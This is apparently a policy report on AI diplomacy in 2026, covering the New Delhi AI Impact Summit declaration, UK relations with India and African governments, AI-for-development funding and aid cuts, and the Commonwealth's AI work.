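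Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, called the Impact Summit the biggest AI summit so far, with participants from 118 countries, according to Open's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Highlights Multilingual AI and Data Centre Push at Impact Summit* (2026). Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by attendees, puts attendance at 300,000, half the recorded total, and describes the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". S. Krishnan, the senior official at the IT ministry, said India had deliberately made the event open to give more people access to leading thinkers on AI.

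India presented its own AI policy as an example for other developing countries. As Brookings explains, it wants to use its existing digital public infrastructure, such as the national instant-payment system UPI, to deliver AI services in the country's 22 languages. It does not try to build every part of the technology itself. Vaishnaw said the world was looking to India for an AI system as cheap and scalable as UPI.

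The United States used the summit to promote its exports. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, offered American chips and models as a route to "strategic autonomy", a phrase with obvious appeal in New Delhi. The Americans also presented new export finance and a volunteer corps to help other countries adopt the technology. Britain could not match this offer because the leading chip designers and most frontier AI developers are American.

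Safety was a smaller part of the programme. Yoshua Bengio presented the latest edition of the scientific report that Britain first commissioned at Bletchley. Another session covered how developing economies could shape AI safety standards together and avoid remaining "rule-takers", according to Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, an Indian government release.

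### What the New Delhi Declaration commits countries to

The declaration has a section for each of the seven working groups. The Embassy of India in Belgrade has published the full text as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

| Section | What the endorsers accept |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | They "take note of" a charter to promote access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | They "take note of" a scheme for copying successful uses of AI across regions |
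| Secure and trusted AI | They "recognize" a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | They "take note of" a network of research institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | They "take note of" a platform for exchanging experience |
| Human capital | They "take note of" principles for reskilling and a guide to training workers |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | They "recognize" principles for energy-efficient AI and "take note of" a guide to infrastructure |

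These commitments are very light. In diplomatic language, a government that "takes note of" a document acknowledges that it exists without endorsing what it says. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and the text contains no pledge of money or computing power. It does not use the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier", or refer to the United Nations, human rights or the earlier summits. The section on secure AI acknowledges "the importance of security in AI systems" and favours "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that allow innovation.

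The declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than most people expected, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Britain, China and the United States are all on the embassy's list of endorsers. The total rose as more governments joined, from an early count of 81 in The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* to the embassy's list of 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian government information site Vikaspedia, counts 91 countries and organisations together, so the common figure of more than 90 countries is probably a little too high.

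By the count used for the earlier summits, 43 of the 87 countries (49%) belong to the Global South, a larger share than at Bletchley or in Paris. Cuba, Trinidad and Tobago, and Fiji are the first Caribbean and Pacific island countries to sign a declaration from one of these summits. All of the 28 Bletchley signatories except Nigeria and Türkiye are also on the list.

China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar and Russia all endorsed the text, so India had evidently dropped Chandrasekhar's idea of a consensus among democracies, at least for this purpose. It had also found wording that both Washington and Beijing could accept, but only by including almost no obligations. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and Brookings thinks Washington could endorse the declaration because the commitments were soft and voluntary.

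Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its objections in Paris. The New Delhi text has even less on global governance than the Paris statement, and its passage on security is general. Britain may have considered that passage an improvement, and it had good reasons to please India. But the most obvious change was that the United States signed this time, which supports the view that American policy influenced Britain's refusal to sign in Paris.

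### A correction of Bletchley or a continuation

Indian officials have mostly described their summit as a broader continuation of the series. *India's AI Summit Aims for Impact, Accessibility & Safety in Global South* reports that Vaishnaw named safety as the summit's third objective, after impact and accessibility, and accepted that people's worries about AI called for guardrails. He added that "the regulatory and safety stack", meaning the rules and tools for safe AI, should also be built in India. He was asking for Indian control over safety measures, not rejecting safety as a subject.

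Commentators in India have been more willing to call the change a correction. Singh describes the New Delhi summit as "something quite different" from Bletchley's conversation about existential risk, and says it took up questions that the earlier summits had not prioritised. *India’s opportunity as a Rule-Shaper on Artificial Intelligence*, in the magazine India's World, criticises Bletchley for putting the prevention of catastrophe ahead of mass deployment. It recommends a "middle" path for India, between narrow safety rules and state control.

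The declaration is closer to the commentators' position. Unlike the Seoul and Paris texts, it does not acknowledge Bletchley. American objections to the word "safety" could explain some of its omissions, but they would probably not have prevented a courteous reference to earlier meetings.

India is still interested in human control of AI. Modi told the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026 that humans had to remain at the centre of the technology, according to Prokerala's *PM Modi calls for human-centric AI and Global Cooperation at G7 Summit* (2026). He cited a letter from Pope Leo XIV on "meaningful human control" and set out India's "MANAV" principles (the Hindi word for "human"), which include national sovereignty. India therefore supports the idea behind the Manchester Compact, on the condition that each country keeps authority over its own AI.

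### The British delegation in New Delhi

Britain sent David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, with a message about prosperity. The UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026) called AI "the engine of renewal" and said it would help doctors diagnose faster and teachers adapt lessons to each pupil. Lammy mentioned "robust and fair safety standards", but the announcement contains nothing on frontier models or loss of control. Britain had adapted to its host's agenda. Less than ten months later, Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself beyond human control.

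The British delegation also announced an observatory to support responsible AI in South and South-East Asia, along with two projects for Africa, as part of a £58 million development programme.

India's reception was friendly. According to *UK Deputy PM Lammy in Delhi for AI Summit* (2026), Randhir Jaiswal, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, said that Lammy's visit would strengthen the partnership between the two countries, with a focus on "trusted, inclusive, and responsible" AI. In *UK Brings AI-Focused Diplomacy To India At AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the broadcaster NDTV said that Britain was positioning itself "not just as an AI innovator, but as a convener". But spokespeople usually welcome visitors in such terms, and the NDTV article repeats much of the British announcement. The coverage shows goodwill towards Britain, but not what India thought of British ideas on safety.

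### Corporate influence and the place of civil society

The summit's critics focused on who had influence inside the venue. Alanoca and Okolo report several complaints by Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office. The summit overlapped with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. On the fourth day, the heads of the big technology companies joined the main discussions but civil society organisations did not. The organisers had put Nelson's panel, the only all-women one, in a distant room in the last session of the last day.

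Karen Hao, a journalist on the same panel, warned that companies were gaining control over the words people use about AI, including "sovereignty". Alanoca and Okolo argue that sovereignty is only a marketing slogan when a government builds essential services on closed systems it cannot audit. This criticism is awkward for India, whose AI policy relies heavily on the idea of sovereignty. The AI Now Institute's *Road To Summit Launch Essay* (2026) had already described a tension between India's wish to lead a new kind of technological non-alignment and its dependence on large technology companies.

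The AI Now Institute had also signed the 2023 open letter against corporate dominance at Bletchley. India had corrected one fault of the British summit by letting the public in, but critics found that companies still had privileged access to the main discussions. A Southern host does not guarantee that the people most affected by AI will have a say. The Indian government was pleased with the result, and Vaishnaw said that the world had accepted Modi's vision of human-centred AI.

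### Technology agreements between Britain and India

The British and Indian governments have good relations on technology, which mostly concern business. Their main joint effort is the Technology Security Initiative, which they launched in July 2024 to cooperate on critical technologies, including AI. A trade agreement between them came into force in July 2026. According to *India-UK PMs Pledge Stronger Ties, Trade Growth* (IANS, 2026), Burnham told Modi by telephone at the end of that month that he was personally committed to the technology initiative, and both leaders saw potential for joint work on AI.

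Narayan returned to India in December for a five-day visit, just after Burnham had announced the Manchester Compact. On 3 December Britain named four winners of a competition that pairs British AI developers with Indian companies. Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (2026) describes the pilots:

- Disseqt AI will work with the financial technology company CRED on stress-testing and monitoring AI agents.
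- Exception will test agents for finance and other regulated industries with Infosys.
- Vortex IQ will help HCL find income that companies have earned but failed to collect.
- Network Science will connect more than 100 business systems to several AI models, also with HCL.

Only the first has much to do with safety. All four are commercial trials, and none involves the two governments testing frontier models together. Narayan said the two countries could do "a lot more together" on AI security given the trust between them, which implies that this part of the relationship is less developed.

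According to WebIndia123's *UK, India focusing on semiconductor, AI security partnerships* (2026), Narayan also connected the visit to the Compact, saying that Burnham's position on human control matched the Indian government's focus. Britain wanted the G20 to agree on technical standards that would enforce guardrails on AI, and it would draw on lessons from India's G20 presidency of 2023. He thought the two countries could "lead the way" in shaping a global understanding of those standards.

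This is the closest Britain has come to offering India a share in the Compact, but no Indian minister has publicly accepted it yet. Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026) reported that on the same day S. Jaishankar, the foreign minister, told the conference Narayan was attending that AI would reshape the global order and make national capabilities and trusted partnerships crucial. Britain could qualify as a trusted partner, though Jaishankar's emphasis on national capabilities also gives India a reason to keep its options open. The Indian press was again kind to Narayan. WebIndia123's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan says childhood in India helped him understand* (2026) describes him recalling his early years in Bihar.

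### What India would want in a text

India would probably refuse any arrangement that let a foreign or international body license its AI companies or models. No Indian official appears to have said so about the Compact. This inference rests on the wording India chose in New Delhi, which respects "national sovereignty" and prefers voluntary measures, and on Vaishnaw's wish for a safety system built in India. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, published by the Indian defence think tank IDSA, recommends "accountable voluntary mechanisms" that suit the country's strategic interests.

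The Compact as proposed does not include licences. Its requirement that independent experts check developers could still cause difficulty, depending on who appoints the experts. Modi wants important AI systems to be auditable, so India might accept the principle if Indian institutions could do the auditing at home, but it would have less reason to accept inspectors from London.

A second condition is access to computing power, which Britain can do little to provide. India is looking to Washington for it, and in November 2026 joined the San Francisco Declaration, an American-led agreement on semiconductors, minerals, energy and manufacturing, according to Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). India now has more to lose from a British text that annoys the Americans.

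But India did not insist on firm promises of access in its own declaration, in which countries only took note of a voluntary charter. A reference to that charter in the Compact might therefore be enough for India to sign. The reference would also help India with its neighbours and partners. In September, Jaishankar told a meeting of Southern governments that AI must not create new divides, according to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026). Signing a text that ignored the subject would be awkward for India.

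India also cares about authorship. Since Bletchley it has taken each opportunity to chair a meeting or write the text, and its officials talk about making rules rather than following them. Modi can fairly say that he proposed a compact first. Britain could easily acknowledge this, yet Burnham's announcement does not mention India. Britain has said its AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. If India does not see those standards until they are published, Narayan's talk of leading together will not mean much.

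India would probably rather co-draft an agreement than sign a finished one. It has signed texts that others drafted, including the Bletchley Declaration, but those committed it to almost nothing, and it has refused others, such as the 2024 blueprint on military AI. Co-drafting would also carry risks for India, which would have to defend the result both to Washington and to other Southern governments. Britain could probably get India's signature on a general statement that humans should control AI without India's help in drafting it, but if Britain wants independent checks on developers, it would do better to bring India in before there is a draft.

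## African governments, British funding and African declarations

Britain has offered African governments both AI funding and declarations to sign. On 1 November 2023, the day Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, Britain announced a programme of AI research and training for the continent. Africa is therefore a good place to check whether British funding wins support for British-written texts. African governments have also agreed their own AI texts, whose priorities differ from Britain's.

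### Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda at Bletchley

Ministers from the three African governments at Bletchley mostly talked about economic opportunity, and none of the governments publicly described its invitation as tokenism. Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's minister for the digital economy, told the summit that AI offered "a historical opportunity" for global development, provided it was safe, ethical and inclusive, according to Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley Declaration’*.

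The ministers welcomed the new funding announced in the UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023). Eliud Owalo of Kenya said it would ensure that developing countries "are not left behind in the AI revolution". Paula Ingabire of Rwanda said it would help African countries become "producers, not just consumers", and Tijani spoke of working with "long-standing allies".

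These remarks deserve limited weight, because ministers hardly ever criticise a donor in the donor's own press release. Some of the Nigerian coverage also came from British officials. Daily Trust's *Bletchley Declaration* cites a press officer at the British Deputy High Commission and repeats much of the British announcement. But Nigeria's ministry issued its own statement, in which Tijani called the British programme "a significant step". TheCable's *Nigeria joins $100 million global partnership to leverage AI for development*, which reports the statement, is entirely about the funding and does not mention the declaration.

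The three governments had some reason to regard the invitation as recognition, even if they did not say so. Condia noted that all three ranked among the ten African governments best prepared for AI. Rwanda had adopted a national AI policy that April, with a five-year budget of about $76.5 million. Nigeria had just launched grants for 45 start-ups and researchers.

The complaints came from people outside these governments, such as the Ugandan journalist Katusiime, who called the summit a snub. Even in Katusiime's article, the Ugandan technologist Michael Niyitegeka was more concerned about money. He said promising AI tools remained "lab products" because nobody would pay to take them beyond the prototype.

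Ingabire has since described what an African government would want from a global agreement. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, a moderator reminded her of Bletchley and asked whether a global compact on AI was possible. She thought it was, but said that it "has to reflect the different contexts, cultural, linguistic, everything", according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026). She wanted a few non-negotiable standards for everyone who builds or deploys AI, which each country would apply to its own problems.

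Ingabire was speaking nine months before Britain proposed the Manchester Compact, but her remarks suggest that Rwanda would consider a short text with firm common standards and national discretion over the rest. She also said that Rwanda writes rules for particular uses of AI and avoids "a very abstract regulatory framework". She expects foreign partners to train Rwandans and develop systems with them, not just train a model on Rwandan data and leave an application behind.

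Nigeria has kept up its contacts with Britain, though not necessarily because of Bletchley. It organised three meetings to plan a National AI Trust, and the only one abroad was in London, according to its host, Warwick Business School. Tijani graduated from the school, which may explain the choice. When he attended the Paris summit in 2025, his ministry's weekly bulletin described a meeting between President Bola Tinubu and the head of Google as a key highlight (Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation & Digital Economy, *#WeekInReview*, 2025). Nigeria seems to value access to companies at least as much as the summit texts.

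### The AI for Development programme

Britain and its partners announced the £80 million AI for Development programme at Bletchley. Britain pledged £38 million, Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) £20.5 million and the Gates Foundation £24.7 million, according to LBC's *UK pledges £38 million for AI projects including labs in Africa*.

*AI for Development* (2025), the first annual review of the programme by the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), explains that Britain joined work on AI research in Africa that IDRC and Sweden's development agency had been funding since 2020. The British phase runs from April 2024 to March 2029. By the time of the review, it was a £63.6 million partnership between Britain and IDRC, with £53 million from Britain.

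The table compares the aims announced at Bletchley with the results in the review and Britain's later announcements.

| Aim in November 2023 | Progress |
|---|---|
| At least 8 AI labs at African universities | 12 labs in 11 countries by spring 2025, 10 of them with British money; the Nigerian and Ethiopian labs had yet to open |
| Sound AI rules in at least 10 countries | Researchers on the programme had informed 11 policies or regulations by spring 2025, not all of them national |
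| AI that works in 46 African languages | An £8 million languages hub with the Gates Foundation, now aiming at 40 languages |
| At least 5 African countries with global influence on AI | No direct measure in the review |
| Lower barriers for African innovators | Plans for a shared computing hub at the University of Cape Town, which Britain announced in February 2026 |

The programme passed its target for labs quickly, partly because some already existed. It is too early to say much about its benefits. By April 2025 Britain had paid out £6.5 million, about an eighth of its share. The programme had supported 19 graduate students and reached 1,100 people, all through health projects that began in the earlier phase. FCDO scored the first year A+, but its own staff led the review, and most of the targets were for preparations such as events, publications and new labs.

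The projects are practical. A Kenyan team is building a tool that translates spoken English into Kenyan Sign Language. Ghanaian researchers have trained a model to identify mosquito species from the sound of their wings, and a South African group makes air-quality sensors for about $100 each. These projects have little to do with frontier AI. IDRC has since announced that the programme will also cover AI safety, peace and security, through the African safety hub that Britain and Canada fund.

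The programme has also helped researchers who advise governments. FCDO reports that they contributed to the national AI strategies of Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda, and to the African Union's strategy. But British influence on the African Union's text was probably small, because British funding began only in April 2024, three months before the Union adopted the strategy. FCDO mentions both consultation and drafting but does not say who wrote what.

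### Cuts to British aid

Britain is cutting its total aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. The FCDO's programme budget will fall by a third, from £9.3 billion in 2024/25 to £6.19 billion in 2027/28, according to Bond (2025), a network of British development charities.

African countries will lose more British aid than most. Bond's *New FCDO Annual Report lays bare devastating cuts to the poorest* (2026) calculates that ten of the 17 African countries that received direct British aid will receive almost none by 2028/29. Direct aid to Malawi and Mozambique will fall by 90%. FCDO told Bond that it would use the small remaining budgets for "smart, catalytic finance" in countries without large humanitarian needs.

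AI funding has so far avoided the worst of this. In February 2026, the UK government put its contribution to AI for Development at £58 million, £20 million more than it had pledged at Bletchley. It has also announced a related programme on scientific discovery, according to FCDO's *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs*.

The money may be less secure than it looks. In *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, Vota (2026) found only one budget line for digital work in FCDO's spending plans, worth £70 million over three years. The AI for Development programme could take up about half of it, though he could not confirm that this line funds the programme. The development policy that FCDO published in July 2026 does not list digital technology as a priority. Vota, who has long written about technology in aid, warns that ministries in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and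 Rwanda may budget for British support that never comes.

The United States has already shown that a donor can leave quickly. Its aid agency, USAID, joined the funders behind AI for Development and helped pay for a computing project, but by the 2025 review FCDO described USAID's involvement as "previous".

No African minister appears to have publicly linked the aid cuts to Britain's AI diplomacy, so the cuts' political effect is unknown. They will still make some conversations harder. If British diplomats ask Malawi or Mozambique to support an AI agreement in 2027, those governments will be losing most of their direct British aid, and a £58 million programme spread over many countries can't make up for the loss.

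### Kenya in the network of AI safety institutes

Kenya built on its early involvement in November 2024, when it became the only African founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reported. The other nine members, including Britain and the United States, had all adopted the leaders' declaration in Seoul, but Kenya had not. It was joining a group that had previously met without any African government.

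Kenya had prepared for such a role. In March 2024, President William Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology, the first such post in Africa. Opoku, who runs an index of African AI governance, calls what followed "a masterclass in deliberate, strategic positioning" in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*. Opoku thinks Kenya is now a peer in global discussions.

His evidence is mostly about visibility, such as memberships and awards. The most solid achievement he cites is a UN resolution on the environmental effects of AI, which Kenya proposed and got passed at the UN Environment Assembly in December 2025. But Kenya hosted that meeting and could have proposed the resolution without belonging to the safety network.

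Technical gains are harder to find. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026), who sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, describes Kenya's membership as an encouraging first step. She adds that the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier models, contribute test standards and run independent tests. Neither she nor Opoku mentions a frontier model that Kenya has tested through the network.

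Orembo also questions what the network tests for. She distinguishes the risks of a model, such as deceiving its users or helping someone make a biological weapon, from the risks of deploying it in a particular place. A model can pass every frontier test and still do harm in a country where nobody has checked it in the local language or where people cannot appeal an automated decision. She cites the UN's scientific panel on AI, which found that AI translation had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides.

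Orembo accepts that the frontier risks are real, so she is arguing for more testing. She would like the African Union to run a regional safety institute, since few of its members could afford their own. Burnham's offer to share the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute might therefore appeal to Kenya, but only if it included testing in African languages and conditions.

### What African texts ask for

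The African Union adopted its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. Nalwoga (2026) describes it as a development-focused plan that emphasises control over data, ethics and inclusive governance. According to the African Observatory on Responsible AI, a research group that AI for Development supports, the strategy divides the risks of AI into four categories:

- Environmental risks, such as the energy and water that data centres use, and the dumping of old hardware in Africa.
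- System-level risks, such as damage to democracy and greater inequality.
- Structural risks, such as cyberattacks, bias, loss of privacy and job losses.
- Risks to African values, such as the loss of indigenous knowledge when AI models include too little African language and culture.

The list clearly covers misuse, under cyberattacks and damage to democracy, but not loss of control. The difference from Britain is therefore smaller than critics of Bletchley sometimes suggest, though it is greatest on the subject of the Manchester Compact.

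In April 2025 Rwanda hosted the first Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, where participants issued the Africa Declaration on AI. Computing power dominated the discussion. Darlington Akogo, a Ghanaian AI entrepreneur, said participants had identified it as the continent's biggest challenge (African Business, *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit*, 2025). Africa News Agency cites an estimate that Africa has 0.1% of the world's computing power. CIPESA (2025) lists datasets, skills, commercial uses and governance as the other priorities.

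President Paul Kagame wanted Africa to be "an active player" in AI and not just a market, but he also said governments should "go back to the drawing board" and build better internet connections, as the Bantu Gazette reported. Many countries still have basic work like this to do before they can take up frontier AI.

The declaration also proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which would draw on public, private and charitable money. Britain's total contribution to AI for Development is little more than a thousandth of that. African governments have yet to show where the money for the fund would come from. Brookings' *AI is not Africa's savior* says the declaration will succeed only if its signatories follow through. It also criticises earlier declarations, including Bletchley's, for providing little information about how governments would carry them out or what their funding achieved.

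South Africa took up the same priorities during its G20 presidency in 2025, when it launched an "AI for Africa Initiative" in Cape Town. The G20 leaders' declaration from Johannesburg that November supported better African access to computing power, training, representative data and infrastructure. Britain, a G20 member, had already responded with new projects. The UK government is funding one of them, a £2.75 million alliance to study which uses of AI benefit society, with IDRC and the charity Community Jameel. The African Union has its own seat at the G20, which makes it a promising place for Africa to press these demands, although the United States has shut South Africa out of its 2026 presidency.

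African ministers made similar requests in New Delhi. Kenya's ICT minister, William Kabogo, said that "true access means access to the foundations of AI", including affordable computing, trusted cloud services and representative data. He warned that AI that did not work in Kiswahili and other African languages would not serve people fairly, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026). Botswana's assistant minister named data, expertise and investment as his country's priorities.

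| Subject | African priority | British position |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Often the first demand | One shared hub in Cape Town |
| Data | Representative datasets, under national control | Grants for new datasets |
| Skills | Training, and joint development with foreign partners | University labs and scholarships |
| Languages | AI that works in African languages | A hub for 40 languages |
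| Finance | A $60 billion African fund | £58 million for AI for Development, which also covers Asia |
| Misuse | Mainly cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to elections | Central at Bletchley and in the Compact |
| Loss of control | Absent from the African Union's four risk categories | Central at Bletchley and in the Compact |

Britain has responded to nearly every African priority, but through its aid budget rather than in the agreements it drafts. Any safety commitments African governments make would be written into those agreements, while they have to trust that the aid will continue. The aid cuts have made this offer weaker than it was in 2023.

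### African complaints about New Delhi

If African governments objected mainly to Western control of the summits, their representation should have improved greatly when India hosted. The Standard's *Global South voices can shape artificial intelligence agenda* (2026) reported that an organiser of a preparatory forum in Nairobi predicted more than 40 African countries would take part. The article contrasted this with the "limited African representation" at Bletchley.

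Nalwoga wrote with disappointment that African voices were "largely absent from high-level sessions", and that African civil society groups, academics and business leaders were on the margins of an event meant to promote cooperation within the Global South. She counted two African leaders, from Mauritius and Seychelles, and ministers from Egypt, Kenya, Rwanda and Togo.

Nalwoga's figures are too low. The plenary speakers also included ministers or deputy ministers from Botswana, Morocco, Tanzania, Uganda and Zimbabwe, which brings the total to at least 11 governments. Rwanda also co-chaired the working group on human capital, as she acknowledges. Her count of 11 African endorsements is one short of the final number. The 90-country list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), slightly longer than the Belgrade embassy's, includes 12: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius,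 Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania.

Her main complaint still holds after these corrections. More African countries signed in New Delhi than at earlier summits, but more countries from the rest of the world signed too, and Africa's share barely changed.

| Summit text | African signatories | All countries | African share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 3 | 28 | 11% |
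| Paris, 2025 | 7 | 58 | 12% |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 12 | 90 | 13% |

African countries make up 28% of the UN's members, so they were under-represented by about half whether Britain, France or India was the host. Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest economies, are missing from India's list, although Nigeria had signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. Uganda and Zimbabwe spoke at the plenary but are not on the list either.

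Nalwoga suggests that India consulted African countries too little or that its agenda did not match their priorities. The second explanation is less convincing, because the New Delhi text covers access, skills and infrastructure, which African governments have requested for years. Some governments may not have completed their approval procedures in time. A more basic obstacle, she adds, is that many African governments cannot afford to attend every global meeting. The African Observatory on Responsible AI has asked the UN to pay for travel and to hold sessions in African cities.

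An African host has faced this kind of criticism too. Obia (2025) writes in *Pioneering new approaches to AI through participation* that the Kigali summit was invitation-only and aimed mainly at companies and regulators. Researchers and campaigners met online just before it to make up for their exclusion. Britain therefore can't assume that African governments resent Bletchley in particular, and handing the chair to someone else wouldn't solve the problem. Paying for delegations to attend the Compact negotiations might help more.

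### What the funding has bought

British funding has brought some goodwill and good access to officials. Three Senegalese ministers and the British envoy attended the launch of Senegal's new AI labs in January 2025. The FCDO reports a sharp rise in African governments' interest in the programme. Some of the researchers the programme supports help write national strategies, so British officials know people who may later advise on a British text.

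There is much less evidence that the funding persuades governments to sign declarations. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the day Britain announced the programme, and the announcement promised specific help to Kenya and Nigeria. But all three also signed the Paris statement that Britain refused to sign, so they do not follow Britain's lead. Britain has since funded labs in Ethiopia, Ghana, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda, and none of these countries has joined the Bletchley Declaration. This is only weak evidence that funding doesn't lead countries to sign, since Britain may never have asked them to.

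The most informative case is Tanzania, which has a lab with British funding and joined China's new AI organisation in July 2026. The two are compatible, and the Tanzanian government may see no reason to choose between them. If so, British grants have not bought exclusivity, and British diplomats would be unwise to expect it.

British funding has not made its recipients adopt British priorities either. In its submission to the UN's dialogue on AI, the African Observatory praised AI for Development, the programme that helps to fund it, but asked for a global fund for computing power, red lines based on human rights and a UN role in setting enforceable minimum standards. It did not raise loss of control over frontier AI. This independence reflects well on the programme and makes the research more useful to African governments, but it also means Britain can't treat the researchers as advocates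 for the Compact.

Britain also has competitors. The French embassy in Ghana gave €1.03 million to a lab that Britain supports, and the Gates Foundation is paying for a $7.5 million AI centre in Rwanda. When the US official Michael Kratsios promoted American AI exports in New Delhi, he told developing countries that they had too often received "largely symbolic gestures that came with an ideological lecture". A government with several such offers has little need to sign a declaration in return for any one of them.

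Most African governments have made too few official statements to judge how they have received British AI diplomacy. Ethiopia, Ghana, Senegal, Tanzania and Uganda have accepted British support without saying much in public about British ideas on frontier AI. Kenya's statements on the safety network are mostly courtesies, and Nigeria's are mostly about growth. Only Rwanda has described the kind of global compact it could accept. Ingabire's condition was that the text should reflect different national contexts, and she did not ask for money.

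## The Commonwealth and the colonial past

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all belong to the Commonwealth. Forty-eight of its members had no representative at Bletchley, including New Zealand, which was invited. The association could help Britain reach governments it has so far missed, but its colonial history could also work against Britain, because a government that wants Britain to answer for slavery may not want to accept AI rules Britain has written. There is little evidence for either effect.

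### How the Commonwealth reaches decisions

Commonwealth heads of government meet every two years and agree a communiqué by consensus. Nothing they agree is legally binding on members. A secretariat in London prepares the meetings and runs programmes in between.

Britain does not control the Commonwealth, though its London headquarters can give that impression. The secretary-general, Shirley Botchwey, is a former foreign minister of Ghana, and the country that hosted the last summit chairs the association until the next one. Samoa's finance minister presided when foreign ministers met in London in March 2026 (Commonwealth, 2026). King Charles III is head of the Commonwealth but stays out of politics.

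Under consensus, any member can resist wording it dislikes, but one member will struggle to keep a popular subject off the agenda. In October 2024 Britain wanted the leaders' summit in Samoa to avoid reparations for slavery, but all 56 governments accepted a document that acknowledged calls for "discussions on reparatory justice", according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. Keir Starmer had vowed neither to apologise nor to discuss reparations, and according to AAP's *Commonwealth nations make first ocean declaration*, he mostly kept that promise. Other members might similarly accept a British text on AI once they had removed anything against their interests.

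Britain also missed the best opportunity to propose one. Commonwealth leaders met in Antigua and Barbuda from 1 to 4 November 2026, before Andy Burnham announced the Manchester Compact on 30 November. On the usual timetable they will not meet again until 2028, after Britain's G20 presidency has ended. Britain could still take the Compact to a meeting of Commonwealth ministers in 2027, but that would carry less weight than a leaders' meeting.

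### The Commonwealth's own work on AI

In April 2023, before Britain held its AI summit at Bletchley, the Commonwealth Secretariat launched the Commonwealth Artificial Intelligence Consortium with companies, universities and non-profit organisations. The partners included Microsoft, the chip designer NVIDIA and the University of California, Berkeley, as well as two British organisations, Google-owned DeepMind and the technology centre Digital Catapult. The Commonwealth (2023) said the consortium would pay particular attention to the association's 33 small states, none of which attended the summit.

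Rwanda chairs the consortium's steering committee. The co-chairs are NVIDIA, the Secretariat and CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, according to the Commonwealth. The Commonwealth's *‘We must leave no one behind’* reports that the consortium agreed an action plan in October 2023, with working groups on policy, training, data and infrastructure, and research. Six member countries offered to champion AI at home and across the Commonwealth.

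The consortium and the Secretariat have since offered mostly practical help. The Secretariat set up an AI academy and, with the chip company Intel, built StrategusAI, a tool that helps officials write policies. The Indian and Fijian high commissioners in London spoke at its launch, according to eTrade for all's *The Commonwealth Secretariat and Intel launches StrategusAI*. The consortium also plans to work on climate change, health and cybersecurity, the Commonwealth reports.

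The British government does not appear among the consortium's leaders. Rwanda, Australia and the Secretariat have more obvious roles, and the known British partners are a company and a technology centre. Britain therefore can't assume that the consortium would promote the Compact, though the AI Security Institute might be able to contribute through the planned cybersecurity work. NVIDIA is also a co-chair, which is the kind of corporate influence that campaigners criticised at both Bletchley and New Delhi.

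The Commonwealth's *Leaders’ Statement* (2024) and its attached communiqué have a similar emphasis on development. The leaders asked for AI that is "safe, secure, trustworthy, human-centric" and inclusive. They wanted to close the digital divide, protect human rights and help members build the capacity to use AI. Their main paragraph on AI does not mention frontier models or loss of control.

In the same paragraph, the leaders listed the Global Partnership on AI, UN resolutions and a "New Delhi Declaration" as relevant international work on AI. The declaration was probably the one that the partnership adopted in New Delhi in December 2023. Britain approved the text, but the list leaves out its Bletchley summit, whose declaration Britain and several other members had signed a year earlier. In another paragraph, the leaders welcomed offers from India and Singapore to share their experience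 with AI, and mentioned no such offer from Britain.

The 2026 meeting in Antigua was mainly about trade. The Commonwealth (2026) announced half a billion dollars in new commitments for renewable energy, young people's skills and trade, and its summary of the meeting does not mention AI. The closest item is a planned fund to teach digital skills to about 10 million young adults. Coto (2026) reported in *Dozens of Commonwealth leaders descend on Antigua during global political turbulence* that Botchwey hoped companies and charities would help pay for it.

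### Whether members sign and vote with Britain

Commonwealth members have no record of voting as a bloc on AI at the UN, where the main AI resolutions of 2024 passed without a vote. They have split over autonomous weapons. On 1 November 2023, the day of the Bletchley Declaration, India voted against a resolution on these weapons in a UN committee, while Britain supported it.

Five of the twelve Southern governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration belong to the Commonwealth: India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Singapore.

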